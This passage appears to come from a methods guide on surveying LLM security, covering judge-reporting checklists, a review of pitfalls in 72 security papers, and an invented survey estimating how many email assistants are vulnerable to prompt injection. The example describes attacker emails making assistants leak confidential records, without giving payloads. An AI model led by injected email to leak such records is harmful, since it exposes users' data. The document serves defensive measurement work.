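Fiedler's checklist for language model judges adds that a report should explain which sources of uncertainty its interval includes. Readers can't tell from the interval alone whether it treats the scanner's accuracy as known. Fiedler also recommends weakening the claim when the judge turns out to be poor, instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

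Research on language model security often omits this information. Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on the subject that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers read each paper and looked for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. Six of the pitfalls apply directly to a prevalence survey:

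| Pitfall | Papers fully, partly or probably affected | How it could affect a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear model version | 62 | Nobody can repeat the test or explain a later change |
| Data leakage | 47 | Developers have already trained on the attacks |
| Conclusions about untested models | 34 | Results for copies may not hold for live products |
| Text cut to fit the model | 24 | The judge never sees the part of a reply that contains the leak |
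| Sensitivity to wording | 23 | Different instructions to the judge would change the count |
| Unchecked labels from a model | 15 | The judge's errors go straight into the estimate |

The other three pitfalls (poisoned training data, training on other models' output, and reliance on irrelevant patterns) mainly affect surveyors who train their own scanner or judge. None of the 62 papers with an unclear model version discussed the problem, although it is one of the easiest pitfalls to fix.

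The review covers research papers, nearly half of which use language models to find or repair flaws in other software, so its percentages don't describe application surveys. Its counts also depend on whether likely cases are included. Data leakage was certain throughout only 15 papers, and the total includes another 27 in which it was likely. The readers' initial agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55, although only 25 of the 648 ratings needed a group discussion. Reporting raw counts alongside percentages lets readers notice inconsistencies. For example, the review gives the share of papers in which unchecked labels were fully present as 15.3%, but the count beside it is eight, and eight of 72 is 11.1%.

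The following paragraph reports an invented survey, with invented numbers, in the form that the checklist recommends.

> Invented example: We estimate that 45% of email assistants in three app stores were vulnerable to prompt injection on 1 March 2027 (95% confidence interval 33% to 58%). An assistant counted as vulnerable if a stranger who could only send it email had at least a 50% chance of making it leak a confidential record within ten attempts. From a list of 4,800 products made on 1 February, we drew 640 at random. Forty no longer worked, the owners of 200 refused consent, and we tested the other 400 in mailboxes that contained only invented records. Our scanner sent each assistant ten messages and flagged 120 (30%). In a separate check that week, it flagged 60 of 100 assistants with planted flaws and cleared 95 of 100 without them. We corrected the count with the Rogan–Gladen estimator.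 The interval includes the uncertainty in all three samples but does not account for refusals. If the refusers' assistants were between 0.5 and 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable as those we tested, prevalence among the 600 working products would be 38% to 53%, before sampling error. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case our estimate is too low. At least 230 of the 400 assistants used one developer's models, so the interval may also be too narrow. The appendix lists the model versions, the judge's instructions and its error rates. We reported every confirmed flaw to the product's owner by 8 March, and we know of no harm to users.
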